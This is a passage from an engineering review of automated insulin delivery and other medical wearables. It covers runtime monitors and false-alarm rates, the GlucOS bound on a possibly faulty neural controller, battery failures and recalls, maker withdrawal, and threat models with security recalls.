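This is a strong result for long-term use because it doesn't require exchangeability. But the 96/T bound takes a long time to become useful. Over a day's 288 forecasts it allows a deviation of 33 percentage points, which guarantees little, and over a month it allows 1.1 points. The band also widens only after misses, and one of those misses may be the low that the monitor was supposed to predict.

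If a predicted low leads the pump to stop or the wearer to eat, the low may not happen, and the method then counts a correct warning as a forecast error. Engineers have to exclude those cases or model what would have happened without the intervention.

### Why most alarms could be false

A small error rate adds up over the 105,120 checks that an AID system makes in a year. If the monitor wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of them, that is about 105 false alarms a year. Suppose there are also ten real hazards and the monitor detects 95% of them, or 9.5 on average. The share of alarms that are true is then

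9.5 / (9.5 + 105) ≈ 8%

So eleven out of twelve alarms would be false, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of safe readings. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

The calculation treats each false positive as a separate alarm, which assumes that errors at different checks are independent, but a noisy sensor can cause several in a row. If false positives came in groups of five and the wearer got one alarm per group, there would be 21 false alarms a year and about 31% of all alarms would be true. Grouping alarms is therefore worthwhile, as long as a new hazard during the same hour still triggers an alarm.

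Zhou and colleagues' monitor gave a false alarm in 10% to 12% of the 12-hour simulations that had no hazard. At that rate, a wearer would have a false alarm on roughly 36 to 44 nights a year. This estimate is rough. The simulations contained injected faults that happened to do no harm, and a night without faults might produce fewer false alarms. The simulations also left out meals and exercise, which would probably produce more.

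Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this usually shortens the warning time. They can also have the system respond without waking anyone. If a failed check pauses insulin for a few minutes, a false positive only raises glucose slightly, so the monitor can react much more often than one that sounds an alarm.

### GlucOS, a fallback controller in daily use

GlucOS, the system that the students' alert app belongs to, takes this approach. Venugopalan and colleagues designed it to let people use any predictive dosing algorithm, including a neural network that is faulty or that an attacker has altered. A fallback PID controller, which does not predict future meals, limits what the network can do.

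The limit is based on the observation that a person needs a certain amount of insulin for the food they eat. Over a long enough period, every correct algorithm therefore delivers about the same total, and algorithms differ mainly in timing. Every five minutes, the network and the fallback controller each compute an insulin rate, and the software adds up the differences between them over the past three hours. The network's total may exceed the fallback controller's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin. Beyond that, the software reduces the network's command to stay within the limit.

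For a wearer who needs one unit of background insulin an hour, the network can deliver three units early. If the expected meal arrives, the insulin is already working. If it doesn't, the fallback controller can give less insulin over the next three hours while the liver's steady release of glucose offsets the excess. The bound still leaves some risk, because at 40 mg/dL per unit, three units could eventually lower glucose by 120 mg/dL, and some of that drop may come before the liver has released enough glucose to offset it.

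The researchers tested the bound on 21 virtual patients with a network that gave ten times the insulin it had calculated. Without the bound, time in range was 0% and glucose was below 70 mg/dL all the time. With the bound, time in range was 78.22%, compared with 88.44% for the unaltered network without a bound. The bound therefore protected well against a gross overdose. However, the researchers aimed to keep time below 70 mg/dL under 4%, and they don't divide the remaining 21.78% into high and low glucose, so their results don't show whether the bound met that goal. They also call the simulator FDA-approved, although they used the Python version.

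Bounding the network reduces its benefit when it works properly. Average time in range was 82.48% with the fallback controller alone and 86.84% with the bounded network, which kept most of the network's advantage. It kept almost none of that advantage among adolescents, whose time in range was 81.98% with the fallback, 85.23% with the unbounded network and 82.38% with the bounded one.

A second check concerns the wearer's body. The software uses recent doses and readings to calculate how much glucose should have changed, then compares this with what the sensor shows. If glucose falls faster than expected and the gap is under 30 mg/dL per hour, the system raises its glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If the gap is 30 or more, it stops insulin until the gap closes. If the gap lasts over two hours, it alerts the wearer and switches to manual dosing.

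This check is one of the few that could catch the effect of a hard run after a meal, when no component has failed. In the earlier example, a 30% rise in sensitivity made six units of insulin lower glucose by an extra 72 mg/dL. Spread evenly over three hours, that is 24 mg/dL per hour, which is too little to stop the pump. Working muscles also take up glucose without insulin, so the actual fall may well be fast enough to stop it, but by then the meal dose has already been delivered.

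One person, whom the researchers call Bob, has used the full system for his own insulin since November 2023. In 90 days of his data, the physiology check failed about 1,600 times, or 9.0% of the time. Forty-nine failures lasted half an hour or longer, and the longest was 65 minutes, so the system never switched him to manual dosing. Bob and the researchers reviewed one week in detail and attributed all five long failures that week to exercise. An alarm for every long failure would have sounded about once every two days.

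In Bob's first week using the predictive network exclusively, his time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% on the fallback controller, and he had no readings below 70. The two controllers issued the same command 33.0% of the time. The software used the network's command in another 39.9% of cases and the fallback's in the remaining 27.1%. A week with one person who already had excellent control can show that the design is workable, but not how the bound performs for someone who forgets meals or is going through puberty.

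GlucOS also checks the pump driver, the program that turns a command such as "deliver 3 units" into signals for the pump. A driver that sent this command twice would deliver 6 units. GlucOS compares the signals with the original command and blocks any that don't match. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed toy, the researchers altered the driver to add, drop and change commands, and GlucOS detected every change.

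They also proved parts of the code correct by rewriting the dosing functions in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, and stating what must be true before and after each function runs. This exposed nine bugs in the original program. All were outside the core algorithms, in places that seemed less critical, such as user settings, but they affected dosing through subtle interactions. Testing might have found some of them, but developers tend to test dosing formulas more thoroughly than settings.

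The proof covers the Dafny version. The team translated the corrected code back into the app's own language by hand, line by line, and tested each function. Like other proofs about software alone, the proof stays valid as the patient changes, but it assumes sensor error stays within the manufacturer's stated limits. The safety checks took 19 milliseconds per cycle, a small load for a phone, but 3.5% of cycles, or about ten a day, failed to complete, mostly because of lost contact with the pump.

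### Detecting a meal that nobody announced

GlucOS checks for glucose that falls too fast. An unannounced meal makes glucose rise, and Ngabonziza and colleagues built a detector for such meals as an example of an operational deviation. They call such deviations "unknown unknowns", but they trained the detector on labelled examples of one well-known deviation, so it doesn't show whether unforeseen ones can be detected.

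Their data come from a study of stress in people using an experimental AID system. Five participants had enough recorded snacks without a meal dose, 55 in all. For each snack, the researchers used the readings from 30 minutes before it to two hours after it as an example of a missed announcement, and those from two to four and a half hours after it as an example of no meal. They combined the glucose and insulin readings into a grid of numbers based on the minimal model, treated the grid as a grey-scale image, and trained a separate image classifier for each person.

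Accuracy ranged from 60% to 69%, when guessing would give 50%. Even these figures may be too high. The 55 snacks yielded 1,555 images per class, or about 28 from each snack. The researchers set aside 30% of the data for testing, but they don't say whether all images from one snack were kept in the same set. If they split the images at random, nearly every snack would appear in both sets, and the classifier could do well by recognising images from an afternoon it had trained on. One participant had only seven snacks, so a fair test for that person would use about two.

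The examples without a meal are also unusual, because they always come a few hours after a snack. The classifier may have learned to tell rising glucose from falling glucose, and the examples include no ordinary nights or mornings before breakfast. The formula for the grid also includes the carbohydrate absorbed from the meal. A device can't know this amount for an unannounced meal, and the paper doesn't explain what value to use.

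Suppose the detector were right 65% of the time in both classes, and a wearer had nine such periods a day, one of them with a missed snack. It would average 0.65 true alarms and 2.8 false alarms a day, so about 19% of its alarms would be true.

It would also be late, because each example needs two hours of readings after the snack. By then much of the food has reached the blood, and a full meal dose would act mostly after the glucose it was meant for had gone. The meal detector by Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues needed less than half an hour on average, so it is a far more useful starting point.

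### When the sensor itself is wrong

All these monitors read the same glucose sensor as the controller they check. Zhou and colleagues, *KnowSafe* and GlucOS all assume that the sensor data are correct and leave sensor faults to other methods.

Suppose a faulty sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high, so true glucose of 75 appears as 135. The controller gives insulin as if the wearer were at 135. An STL monitor with a low-glucose threshold of 70 computes a margin of 65 when the true margin is 5. In GlucOS, the fallback controller uses the same reading, so the three-hour bound limits how far the network departs from a dose that is itself too large. The physiology check doesn't detect the error either, because it compares changes in glucose, and a fall from 75 to 65 appears as an equal fall from 135 to 125.

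A monitor can be much less effective than it seems if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller. For example, a monitor might catch 95% of the controller's dangerous errors when the sensor works and none when the sensor is at fault. If half of all dangerous errors come from the sensor, the monitor would catch 47.5% of them overall. Multiplying the controller's error rate by the monitor's 5% miss rate would then underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than ten.

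Zhou and colleagues mention separate sensor checks, including the cumulative sum, which adds up small differences between actual and expected readings and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It can detect a slow error that is too small to notice in any single reading. But the expected readings usually come from a model of the patient, who also changes over time.

If glucose readings run lower than expected for several days, the wearer may have become more sensitive to insulin, or the sensor may be reading too low. Analyzing that sensor's readings alone cannot reliably distinguish the two causes. A more sensitive wearer needs less insulin, but if the sensor is reading too low, the wearer's glucose may already be high, and cutting insulin or eating sugar would raise it further.

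An independent measurement can reveal a sensor fault. A second sensor of the same model helps with random faults but may share a manufacturing defect with the first. A finger-prick blood test would not share that defect, and a monitor could request one whenever a check fails for a long time. For Bob, that would have meant a blood test about every other day.

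## Can power, parts and support be assured for years?

A monitor can ask for a blood test only while the device has power, and the monitor itself uses some of that power. Ngabonziza and colleagues measure sustainability by how long a system runs without a recharge. For a steady load, engineers can calculate this from two numbers:

lifetime = battery capacity / average current

A battery with a capacity of 225 milliamp-hours, typical of a coin cell, can supply 0.1 milliamps (mA) for 2,250 hours, or about 94 days. If a learned model or a runtime monitor draws another 0.05 mA, the battery lasts only 1,500 hours, or about 62 days.

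### Where the current goes

The average current has three main parts:

average current = sensing + computing + radio

A component's average current is the current it draws while active multiplied by the share of time it is active. Suppose the sensor averages 0.03 mA, the processor averages 0.02 mA, and the radio draws 10 mA for 1.5 seconds every five minutes. The radio's average is 10 · 1.5 / 300 = 0.05 mA, which is half the total, although it is on only 0.5% of the time.

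The energy a device uses for computing depends on how often it computes. Saving seven milliseconds per dose in a neural insulin controller saves almost no charge, because the controller runs once every five minutes. A heart monitor has to compute at every beat. In *GeM-REM*, Nabar, Banerjee and colleagues measured the energy a small wearable computer needed to filter an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), find the peaks and compare the beats with a stored model. The computer used 0.79 millijoules per beat. At 60 beats a minute and 3 volts, that is about 0.26 mA, so the computing alone would empty the coin cell in 36 days. Newer processors should need less.

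### Estimating years from hours

Engineers cannot wait ten years for a battery test to finish, so they discharge batteries on a bench, often faster than in normal use, or model energy use from the current in each operating state, as in the sum above. They also extrapolate from short runs. For example, *Compressive sensing of quasi-periodic signals using generative models*, a patent on heart monitoring, describes running a test app on a smartwatch for three hours and measuring how far the battery level fell.

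These estimates hold only while the battery and its load stay as they were in the test. A rechargeable cell that has lost 20% of its capacity would run the example device for 75 days instead of 94. The load can also grow if a software update adds computing or the wearer checks the phone app more often. Repeated reconnection can shorten battery life far more. If a bad link keeps the radio on for 15 seconds in every five minutes instead of 1.5 seconds, the total current rises to 0.55 mA and the battery lasts 17 days.

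Average current also says nothing about peaks. A battery has internal resistance R, so its voltage drops when it supplies a current I:

V = V₀ − I · R

With V₀ = 3 volts and R = 10 ohms, a 10 mA radio burst lowers the voltage by 0.1 volts. If ageing or a defect raises R to 100 ohms, the same burst lowers it by 1 volt, to 2 volts. A processor that needs 2.2 volts then restarts or shuts down, even though the battery may still hold plenty of charge.

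According to the FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), a manufacturing fault in some Accolade batteries could underpower the pacemaker and send it permanently into Safety Mode. This limited backup mode does not regulate every patient's heart properly, and a pacemaker stuck in it must be surgically replaced. The company told the Star Tribune that the risk rises when about four years or less of battery life remain, so a test of a new pacemaker would probably have missed the fault. At that time there were 697 confirmed malfunctions among roughly 203,000 devices, or about one in 290.

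The voltage problem appeared during telemetry, the pacemaker's radio communication with equipment outside the body. In August 2025 Boston Scientific released software that tests the battery and switches off the pacemaker's long-range radio link if internal resistance gets too high. Switching off the link protects the pacing but stops the remote monitoring that would alert a doctor to further trouble. The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* describes two faults in the update. The software did not switch off the link in every situation, and a nearby magnet could make a good battery fail the test.

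A second update followed in March 2026, but one of the battery warnings may still be too sensitive and lead to unnecessary early replacements. By then the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem. That total doesn't separate pacing failures from any harm from early replacement.

### How long current devices last

Ngabonziza and colleagues give lifetimes of one week for glucose sensors, which is now outdated, under 13 days for wearable ECG monitors, and three years for an implanted heart monitor. Dexcom, like MiniMed, now sells a glucose sensor for 15 days of wear, with a 12-hour grace period. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* covers this longer wear for users aged 18 and over. Medtronic's *LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitor (ICM) for cardiac monitoring* gives the implanted monitor a lifetime of 4.5 years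 at standard settings.

Glucose sensors also often fail before the end of their stated life. In Dexcom's study, only 73.9% of sensors lasted the full 15 days. At that rate, about six of the roughly 24 sensors a wearer uses each year would fail early. If failures are independent, the chance that all 24 last is less than one in 1,000. A safety analysis of an AID system should treat early sensor failure as routine.

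Insulin pumps fit the energy definition poorly, because the wearer can replace or recharge the battery at home. The MiniMed 600 and 700 series take an AA battery, and Tandem's t:slim X2 is rechargeable. The time between charges is therefore a poor guide to how many years the pump will work. Some brain stimulators have a sealed battery that surgeons have to replace, and others have one that the patient recharges through the skin. Two stimulators could therefore run for the same time without a recharge, after which one patient might spend an evening recharging and the other might need an operation.

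Some makers save energy on the device by running the learned model elsewhere. Medtronic applies its deep-learning algorithms to LINQ II data after they reach the company's network, so the implant only has to send the data. This works for a monitor whose results a doctor reads later, but an insulin controller has to keep dosing when the wearer is out of range, like the student who lost GlucOS alerts on a canoeing trip.

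Body heat could in principle power a sensor without a battery, but Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that it may yield too little energy for the sensor to keep sending data. Using body heat would suit the 2012 definition of sustainability by Banerjee and colleagues, which emphasizes green energy.

### Sensing when the heart beats but not how

Their remedy, GenCS, reduces how much a heart sensor has to measure and send. It relies on an ECG repeating roughly the same shape at slightly varying intervals.

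The system first records about two minutes of ECG in full and fits a model of this person's beat. From then on, the sensor filters out everything except the tall spike in each beat, called the R peak. The filtered signal is close to zero most of the time, so a few random combinations of its samples are enough to recover it. In symbols, the sensor sends

y = Θx

where x contains n samples of the filtered signal, Θ is a table of random numbers and y contains only m values, with m much smaller than n. Many signals would give the same y, so the phone or watch searches for one with very few non-zero values. This gives the times of the R peaks. The software then draws the stored beat at each peak, stretched to fit the heart rate.

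The paper reports compression five times better than ordinary compressive sensing, which samples the whole ECG. The patent gives the ratios as about 10 and 2, so 1,000 samples become about 100 values instead of 500. But the ratio of 10 requires accepting a 10% error in the timing of the beats. For beats one second apart, that is a tenth of a second, which could matter to a doctor looking for an irregular rhythm.

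The second claim is that the method cuts the energy needed to recover the signal by a factor of about 2.7. This saving is in the phone, which most people can recharge every night, not in the worn sensor. The paper concludes that the phone would last nearly three times as long, but this assumes the phone runs nothing else. According to the patent, the recovery program used 36% of the power consumed by all apps. If that share refers to the older method, cutting it by a factor of 2.7 would make the phone last only about 29% longer.

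The speed claim is more useful. A smartwatch took 2.4 seconds to recover two seconds of ECG with the older method and 1.2 seconds with GenCS. With the older method, the watch would be ten minutes behind after an hour and would eventually run out of memory. With GenCS it keeps up, but the processor is busy 60% of the time, so the battery still limits what the paper calls "unlimited data recovery".

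Ngabonziza and colleagues describe the shape of the beat as "more or less invariant over the lifetime of a user", but a heart attack or developing heart failure can change it, which is a problem for long-term use. Because the sensor has already removed information about the shape, the software would draw the old, healthy beat at the right times, and the doctor would see a normal-looking ECG from a patient whose heart was failing.

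GeM-REM, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, had a safeguard against this. Its sensor averaged ten beats, compared the average with the stored beat and sent the raw signal if the two differed too much. When the researchers joined a recording of heart failure to a normal one, the sensor reported the change within five beats. The change in that test was sudden, however. The method also used only the central part of the beat, so it could miss disease that shows elsewhere. GenCS drops the comparison, which makes the sensor simpler.

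Raw signals, sent as a safeguard, made up 252 of the 257 kilobytes that GeM-REM sent in recordings of about six hours, and the method compressed the ECG 42-fold. Much looser thresholds raised the compression to 7,892-fold, but the sensor then never sent a raw signal. It sent almost the whole ECG when the threshold for shape was very strict. The energy saving therefore depends on how much change in the heart the designers are willing to miss. The saving would also shrink as a patient's heart became less regular, so the battery could run down fastest in the sickest patients.

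GenCS could recover some of this protection with occasional full recordings. Recording ten seconds in every ten minutes would add 1.7% of the original samples and reduce the compression ratio from 10 to about 8.6. A change that would otherwise never be seen could still go unseen for almost ten minutes.

Research on compression has since turned to neural networks. *Efficient ECG compression and reconstruction via deep compressive sensing and hardware-efficient models* (Lal, Ajbani and colleagues, 2026) uses deep learning to compress and reconstruct the signal. A network need not insert one fixed beat, but it may still reconstruct a rare beat shape badly if its training data contained few examples.

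None of these methods helps much with insulin delivery, because a glucose sensor produces very little data to compress. It produces 288 samples a day, while an ECG sensor that takes 250 samples a second produces 21.6 million.

### Two pump battery failures in 2024

The energy problems that regulators recorded in insulin pumps had other causes. On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app, which displays information from the t:slim X2 pump and gives limited control over it. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* describes how the app could crash repeatedly, with the phone's operating system restarting it each time. Each restart caused more Bluetooth communication with the pump, which drained the pump's battery and could shut it down early.

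Insulin delivery stops when the pump shuts down, and a gap of several hours, such as overnight, can lead to ketoacidosis. By 15 April the FDA had recorded 224 injuries and no deaths. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States. Even if all of them had run the faulty version for the full nine weeks, that would be one reported injury per 66 patient-years. These injuries may include milder harm than the severe events counted earlier, but the rate is still high for a fault in an app that does not calculate doses.

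Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged in August that some users' batteries were still draining quickly with version 2.7.1, the first repair. It released version 2.8.2 on 20 August, more than six months after the faulty version.

An energy analysis of the pump alone could have been correct when Tandem carried it out, because the extra load came from a different device. The pump's software could protect the battery by limiting the energy used to communicate with the phone. If the software in the example device limited the phone link to 0.05 mA above its normal current, the battery would last at least 62 days however often the phone reconnected. The wearer might lose the display for a while, but insulin delivery would continue. Engineers could prove that the code enforces this limit without modelling the patient.

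That proof would still depend on the hardware drawing the current its designers expect, which physical damage could change. In 2024 Medtronic, which then made the MiniMed pumps, warned that such damage could shorten battery life in all 600 and 700 series pumps. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* explains that even a single drop can damage the electrical components. The effects can appear later, and they persist after the wearer changes the battery, according to Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2024).

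The pump's low-battery alert normally means that up to ten hours remain. If damage made the pump draw five times its usual current, ten hours would become two. A wearer who saw the alert at bedtime and decided to change the battery in the morning could wake up after hours without insulin. The last alarm, "Replace Battery Now", appears only after delivery has stopped, so it can't warn a sleeping wearer in time. Between January 2023 and September 2024, Medtronic received 170 reports of glucose above 400 mg/dL and 11 of ketoacidosis related to the problem, with no deaths.

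A better energy property for a pump would therefore cover the low-battery warning as well as the total lifetime, for example "at least eight hours of insulin delivery remain when the low-battery alert sounds". Engineers could test this with damaged pumps, old batteries and a phone that keeps reconnecting. The pump could also measure its power use and warn the wearer when it is higher than usual.

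### When the maker withdraws

Long-term use also depends on parts and support, which the energy definition leaves out. An AID wearer needs new sensors and infusion supplies throughout use, and sometimes a replacement pump. Only Boston Scientific could provide the two software updates that the pacemaker patients needed within eight months. A battery can outlast the company that knows how to repair the device, and then nobody fixes software faults or security holes.

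In October 2017, Johnson & Johnson announced that its subsidiary Animas would leave the insulin pump business and that supplies for existing users would end in September 2019. Those users could switch to another maker's pump without surgery, but they had to learn a new system.

People with implants have fewer options. Second Sight, the maker of the Argus II retinal implant, stopped producing it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff the following year. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that users were left with obsolete devices in their eyes and little prospect of repair. A person with an adaptive brain stimulator, which unlike the Argus II is a closed-loop controller, would depend on its maker in the same way.

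The risk also grows with the number of companies a system depends on. Suppose an AID system needs a sensor, a pump, infusion supplies and a compatible phone, each from a different company, and each has a 3% chance per year of being discontinued. The chance that at least one is discontinued within ten years is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%. The 3% is an assumption, but some loss of support is likely over a lifetime of treatment even if each company is fairly dependable.

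Interchangeable parts reduce the harm when one part becomes unavailable. The FDA classifies the Dexcom sensor as an "integrated" glucose monitor, a category for sensors that can work with other digital devices, including automated dosing systems. A pump that accepts sensors from several makers can remain usable if one of those sensors becomes unavailable, whereas the wearer of a pump that accepts only one sensor would have to replace the whole system, even if the pump still worked.

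## Does a security analysis stay valid after release?

When the parts of an AID system come from several makers, the whole system is secure only while each maker keeps its own part secure. Before release, engineers analyse the system's security with a threat model, which describes what needs protection, who might attack it, what attackers could reach and what the engineers are assuming. Those assumptions can fail overnight, when someone publishes a weakness that was in the device all along, whereas a patient's body usually changes over days or years.

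### A threat model for an insulin system

The things to protect, called assets, are mainly the insulin dose and whatever determines it (readings, settings, alarms and software), but they also include the wearer's private data. Possible attackers include a stranger nearby with radio equipment, a criminal group that wants a ransom, a relative who means harm, and the wearer. Some could reach the system only by radio or over the internet, while others could handle the device itself. The analysis also rests on assumptions, for example that nobody outside the company can issue a software update.

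| Part | What an attacker could alter | Possible harm | Assumption that may fail later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | the measurement itself | wrong dose within one cycle | only glucose affects the reading |
| Radio link | readings or dose commands, or whether they arrive | wrong dose, or loss of automation | the encryption is sound and its keys are secret |
| Phone | meal entries, stored history, alarms, sometimes the controller | wrong dose, missing alarms | the operating system still gets security fixes |
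| Pump | dose limits, commands to the motor | too much or too little insulin | only the maker's software runs on it |
| Cloud | patient records, software updates | bad treatment decisions, many wearers affected at once | the company's servers and staff accounts are secure |
| Learned model | its weights, its training data or its inputs | wrong predictions that still look plausible | outsiders don't know how the model works |

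Blocking messages is usually less dangerous than changing them. If readings stop arriving, the pump can go back to its preset rates, which most wearers can tolerate for some hours. A false reading, however, can change the next dose.

The assumption about the learned model is weak from the start if the model runs in a phone app, because everyone who installs the app has a copy. GlucOS doesn't need this assumption, because it has a fallback controller and limits the insulin that even a malicious model can deliver.

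### What researchers have attacked and defended

In *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Niu and Lam (2025) reviewed 76 papers published between 2010 and February 2025 on attacks and defences. They list 16 attacks, of which eleven come from experiments and three from theory. The other two, which they label "real-world", are Medtronic notices about weaknesses in its products, not attacks on patients.

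The early experiments concerned the radio link. In 2011 researchers showed that they could take over an insulin system that lacked standard encryption from at least 20 metres away. Most current products encrypt their messages and check who sent them, although Niu and Lam found that Medtronic disclosed no details about this for the MiniMed 780G.

Later studies cover attacks that use knowledge of the controller or the patient. One theoretical study describes false doses designed to harm a particular person at a particular time while staying within the pump's general limits. In an experiment on a reinforcement-learning controller, changing the readings by about 1 mg/dL led to severe harm over time. Real sensors routinely make larger errors, but those errors aren't chosen to mislead the controller. The attacker in that experiment also needed to know or estimate the model's weights, which is difficult.

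The four groups of defences protect messages, monitor the system for signs of intrusion, check whether a dose fits the patient, and add separate hardware or software as a cross-check. Protecting messages uses energy. In one study, proving who sent a message took more energy than encrypting it, because the proof made the message longer.

Researchers can't attack people's pumps to see whether a detector works, and real records of attacks are rare, so they mostly test on simulated patients. The tests that Niu and Lam compile are hard to compare:

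- One detector had a false-positive rate of 13.5% and missed 2% of attacks in an OpenAPS simulator.
- Another found 91.3% of faults with one false alarm every ten days, but the faults were interrupted insulin, bad sensor data and missed meal announcements, not attacks.
- A third separated attacked from normal data almost perfectly (99.94%, where guessing gives 50%) at high attack rates, but managed only 54.09% at low ones.

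Some studies used a single virtual patient and reported no detection rate. Niu and Lam found no shared evaluation framework designed for AID systems. Such a framework would run every detector on the same attacks and the same patients, and report false alarms per day. It should also include patients whose bodies change over time, because Niu and Lam warn that detectors with a fixed patient model will struggle with those changes. Among the tests whose duration they report, the longest lasted six months.

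### A remote control on sale for 19 years

The consequences of a security weakness can take years to appear, as they did with Medtronic's MiniMed remote controllers. The controllers let wearers of older insulin pumps give themselves a dose by radio, but someone nearby could copy the signal and trigger an unwanted dose. Medtronic distributed them from August 1999 to July 2018 and began a recall on 7 August 2018, according to the FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Remote Controllers Used with Paradigm and 508 MiniMed Insulin Pumps*. SecurityWeek's *Medtronic Recalls Medical Devices Due to Security Risks* traces the recall to weaknesses that researchers found in 2018.

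In June 2019 Medtronic recalled its MiniMed 508 insulin pump and many Paradigm models because an outsider could connect to them and change their settings or stop insulin delivery. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) explains that Medtronic could not update these pumps to remove the risk, so wearers had to replace them. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that about 4,000 US patients used them.

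MedTech Dive (2019) reported in November 2019 that a recall covered just over 1,100 controllers in the United States. Medtronic expanded the recall in October 2021, three years after it began, and the FDA figure rose to 31,310. The FDA notice for the expanded recall includes an instruction to stop using the controllers and return them. A US government health-security alert, HC3's *Medtronic Insulin Pump Remote Controller Amplify Alert* (2021), estimated that more than 31,000 were still in use. That is so close to the recall figure that the estimate probably doesn't account for lost or discarded controllers.

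In 2019 the FDA knew of no patient harm from these weaknesses, and in 2021 a Medtronic spokesperson told Healio that the company had no confirmed reports of anyone manipulating a controller (*Medtronic expands recall of insulin pump controllers due to cybersecurity risks*, 2021). Successful attacks are therefore probably rare, but the evidence is limited, because a wearer who had low blood sugar after an unwanted dose might well blame a mistake in counting carbohydrates. A record without incidents is also a weaker basis for predicting attacks than accidents, because attackers look for the rare conditions in which a device fails, and published weaknesses help them find those conditions.

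### How the assumptions age

Old threat models need revision, as a simple calculation shows. If researchers find a serious weakness in each of the six parts once every ten years on average, a wearer should expect six weaknesses over ten years, and the chance of having none is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. If each takes two months to fix, the wearer spends about one year in ten with a known weakness. If a part can't be fixed, the wearer stays exposed until that part is replaced. The rates are invented, but even a well-designed system will probably need repairs within its useful life.

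Security weaknesses in some old devices can be fixed. *The IoT Within Us*, a blog post by the security company Black Duck, reports that in August 2017 the FDA approved new firmware for 465,000 vulnerable implanted pacemakers. It also reports that in October 2016 Johnson & Johnson warned more than 100,000 patients that an attacker could make their insulin pumps give an overdose. A year later Johnson & Johnson announced it was leaving the pump business, so anyone who kept such a pump could expect little help with weaknesses found afterwards.

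The phone ages differently because the device maker controls neither the phone nor its operating system. The wearer may keep a phone after its maker has stopped issuing security fixes. An operating system update can also disrupt the insulin app, so a cautious wearer may wait until the device maker has tested it. Until then, the phone lacks fixes for weaknesses that attackers can read about. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cyber-physical systems withstand attacks and failures, describes the same two obstacles in many such systems: old parts can't always be upgraded, and the owners of different parts have only partly matching interests.

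Updates are the main remedy, but they also give attackers a way in. Ngabonziza and colleagues report that attackers have compromised medical devices because the devices typically don't check where new software came from. A digital signature, which lets the device verify that the maker approved the file, would block a fake update from an outsider. It would not stop an attacker who had broken into the maker's servers and could sign files there, and one such break-in could affect every wearer. Ngabonziza and colleagues also report that makers often switch off antivirus software, where a device has any, during firmware updates.

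Giving up updates would be worse, because every weakness would then be permanent. A maker can limit the damage from a bad update by keeping the signing key off the update server, releasing the update to a few wearers first, and giving the pump a fixed dose limit that no update can raise. The dose limit needs to be chosen carefully, because an adolescent's insulin need can more than double.

### Why encryption can't correct a false reading

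Encryption makes a message unreadable to outsiders. Authentication shows which device sent it and that nobody changed it on the way, and a counter or time stamp shows that it isn't an old message sent again. These measures don't show that the number in the message is correct.

Suppose a wearer's glucose is 90 mg/dL, and someone interferes with the sensor so that it measures 170. The sensor encrypts that reading and sends it with a valid proof of origin, so the pump accepts it. If the target is 110 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, the controller gives 1.5 units, which would eventually lower the wearer's glucose to about 30 mg/dL.

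Ngabonziza and colleagues call this manipulation at the source. They note that, under certain conditions, interfering with a sensor can make the device run an attacker's code. Niu and Lam's review includes a 2016 experiment in which infrared light blinded a sensor on an infusion pump, and the pump delivered up to 3.33 times the intended amount of fluid.

Shielding and filters at the sensor can block some of this interference. They don't protect against someone who controls the phone, where the software decrypts the reading before using it. These cases require a check on whether the reading is plausible.

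### When the wearer supplies false data

Ngabonziza and colleagues ask what happens when the wearer wants to mislead the system, whereas most threat models treat the wearer as the person to protect. Their examples are type 2 diabetes, addiction and obesity, where treatment depends partly on behaviour and a patient may want the record to look better than it is.

Wearers who falsify their own data need a separate threat model because most of the usual defences don't apply to them. A wearer has the phone's passcode, is allowed to enter meals, and can put the sensor on someone else. Encryption doesn't prevent this because it doesn't check whether the data are true.

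Glucose data can help detect a swapped sensor. Niu and Lam describe a study of 226 adults in which a classifier given 15 days of glucose data correctly judged whether the data belonged to a given person 86.8% of the time. That may be accurate enough to prompt a conversation at the clinic, but it is too unreliable to support an accusation, and collecting 15 days of data takes too long to protect anyone from a wrong dose.

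The motive for false entries also matters. In insulin delivery, wearers who announce food they haven't eaten usually want more insulin, and some pregnant women do it on medical advice. Locking them out could take away a treatment that works better than the alternative. A clinician could instead use the false entries as a sign that the settings don't suit the patient.

Security changes also affect people who modify their devices. Niu and Lam list "do-it-yourself hacking" among the threats to confidentiality, and mention Nightscout, an open-source project that lets families follow glucose readings remotely. They want stronger authentication, partly because home-built systems lack the testing of regulated devices and a company responsible for problems. But some people who built closed loops with OpenAPS relied on the open radio link of older Medtronic pumps to send dosing commands. Closing the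 link would protect these users from strangers but also disable their treatment. A maker could avoid this conflict by giving wearers an authorised, authenticated way to connect other software.

### Checking one signal against another

Ngabonziza and colleagues propose detecting false data with a machine-learning model that learns how one patient's signals normally relate to each other and flags data that break the pattern. For example, an ECG, blood pressure and the pulse signal from a light sensor on the skin all come from the same heartbeat, so a change in one should appear in the others. The researchers prefer this method to using a duplicate sensor because wearable systems usually have only one source for each signal. They report no tests of the detector.

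The proposed check would run in the cloud, where it would examine each stream of data before admitting it to the patient's health record. This would keep false data out of the record, but an insulin controller would already have acted on them. To protect the dose, the check has to run on the phone or the pump within the controller's five-minute cycle.

AID systems also give it less information. They measure glucose and record insulin and meals, and the link between these is loose and delayed. Niu and Lam describe one attempt to add a second body signal by comparing ECG intervals from a wearable sensor with glucose, but they note that the relation is hard to model accurately across patients.

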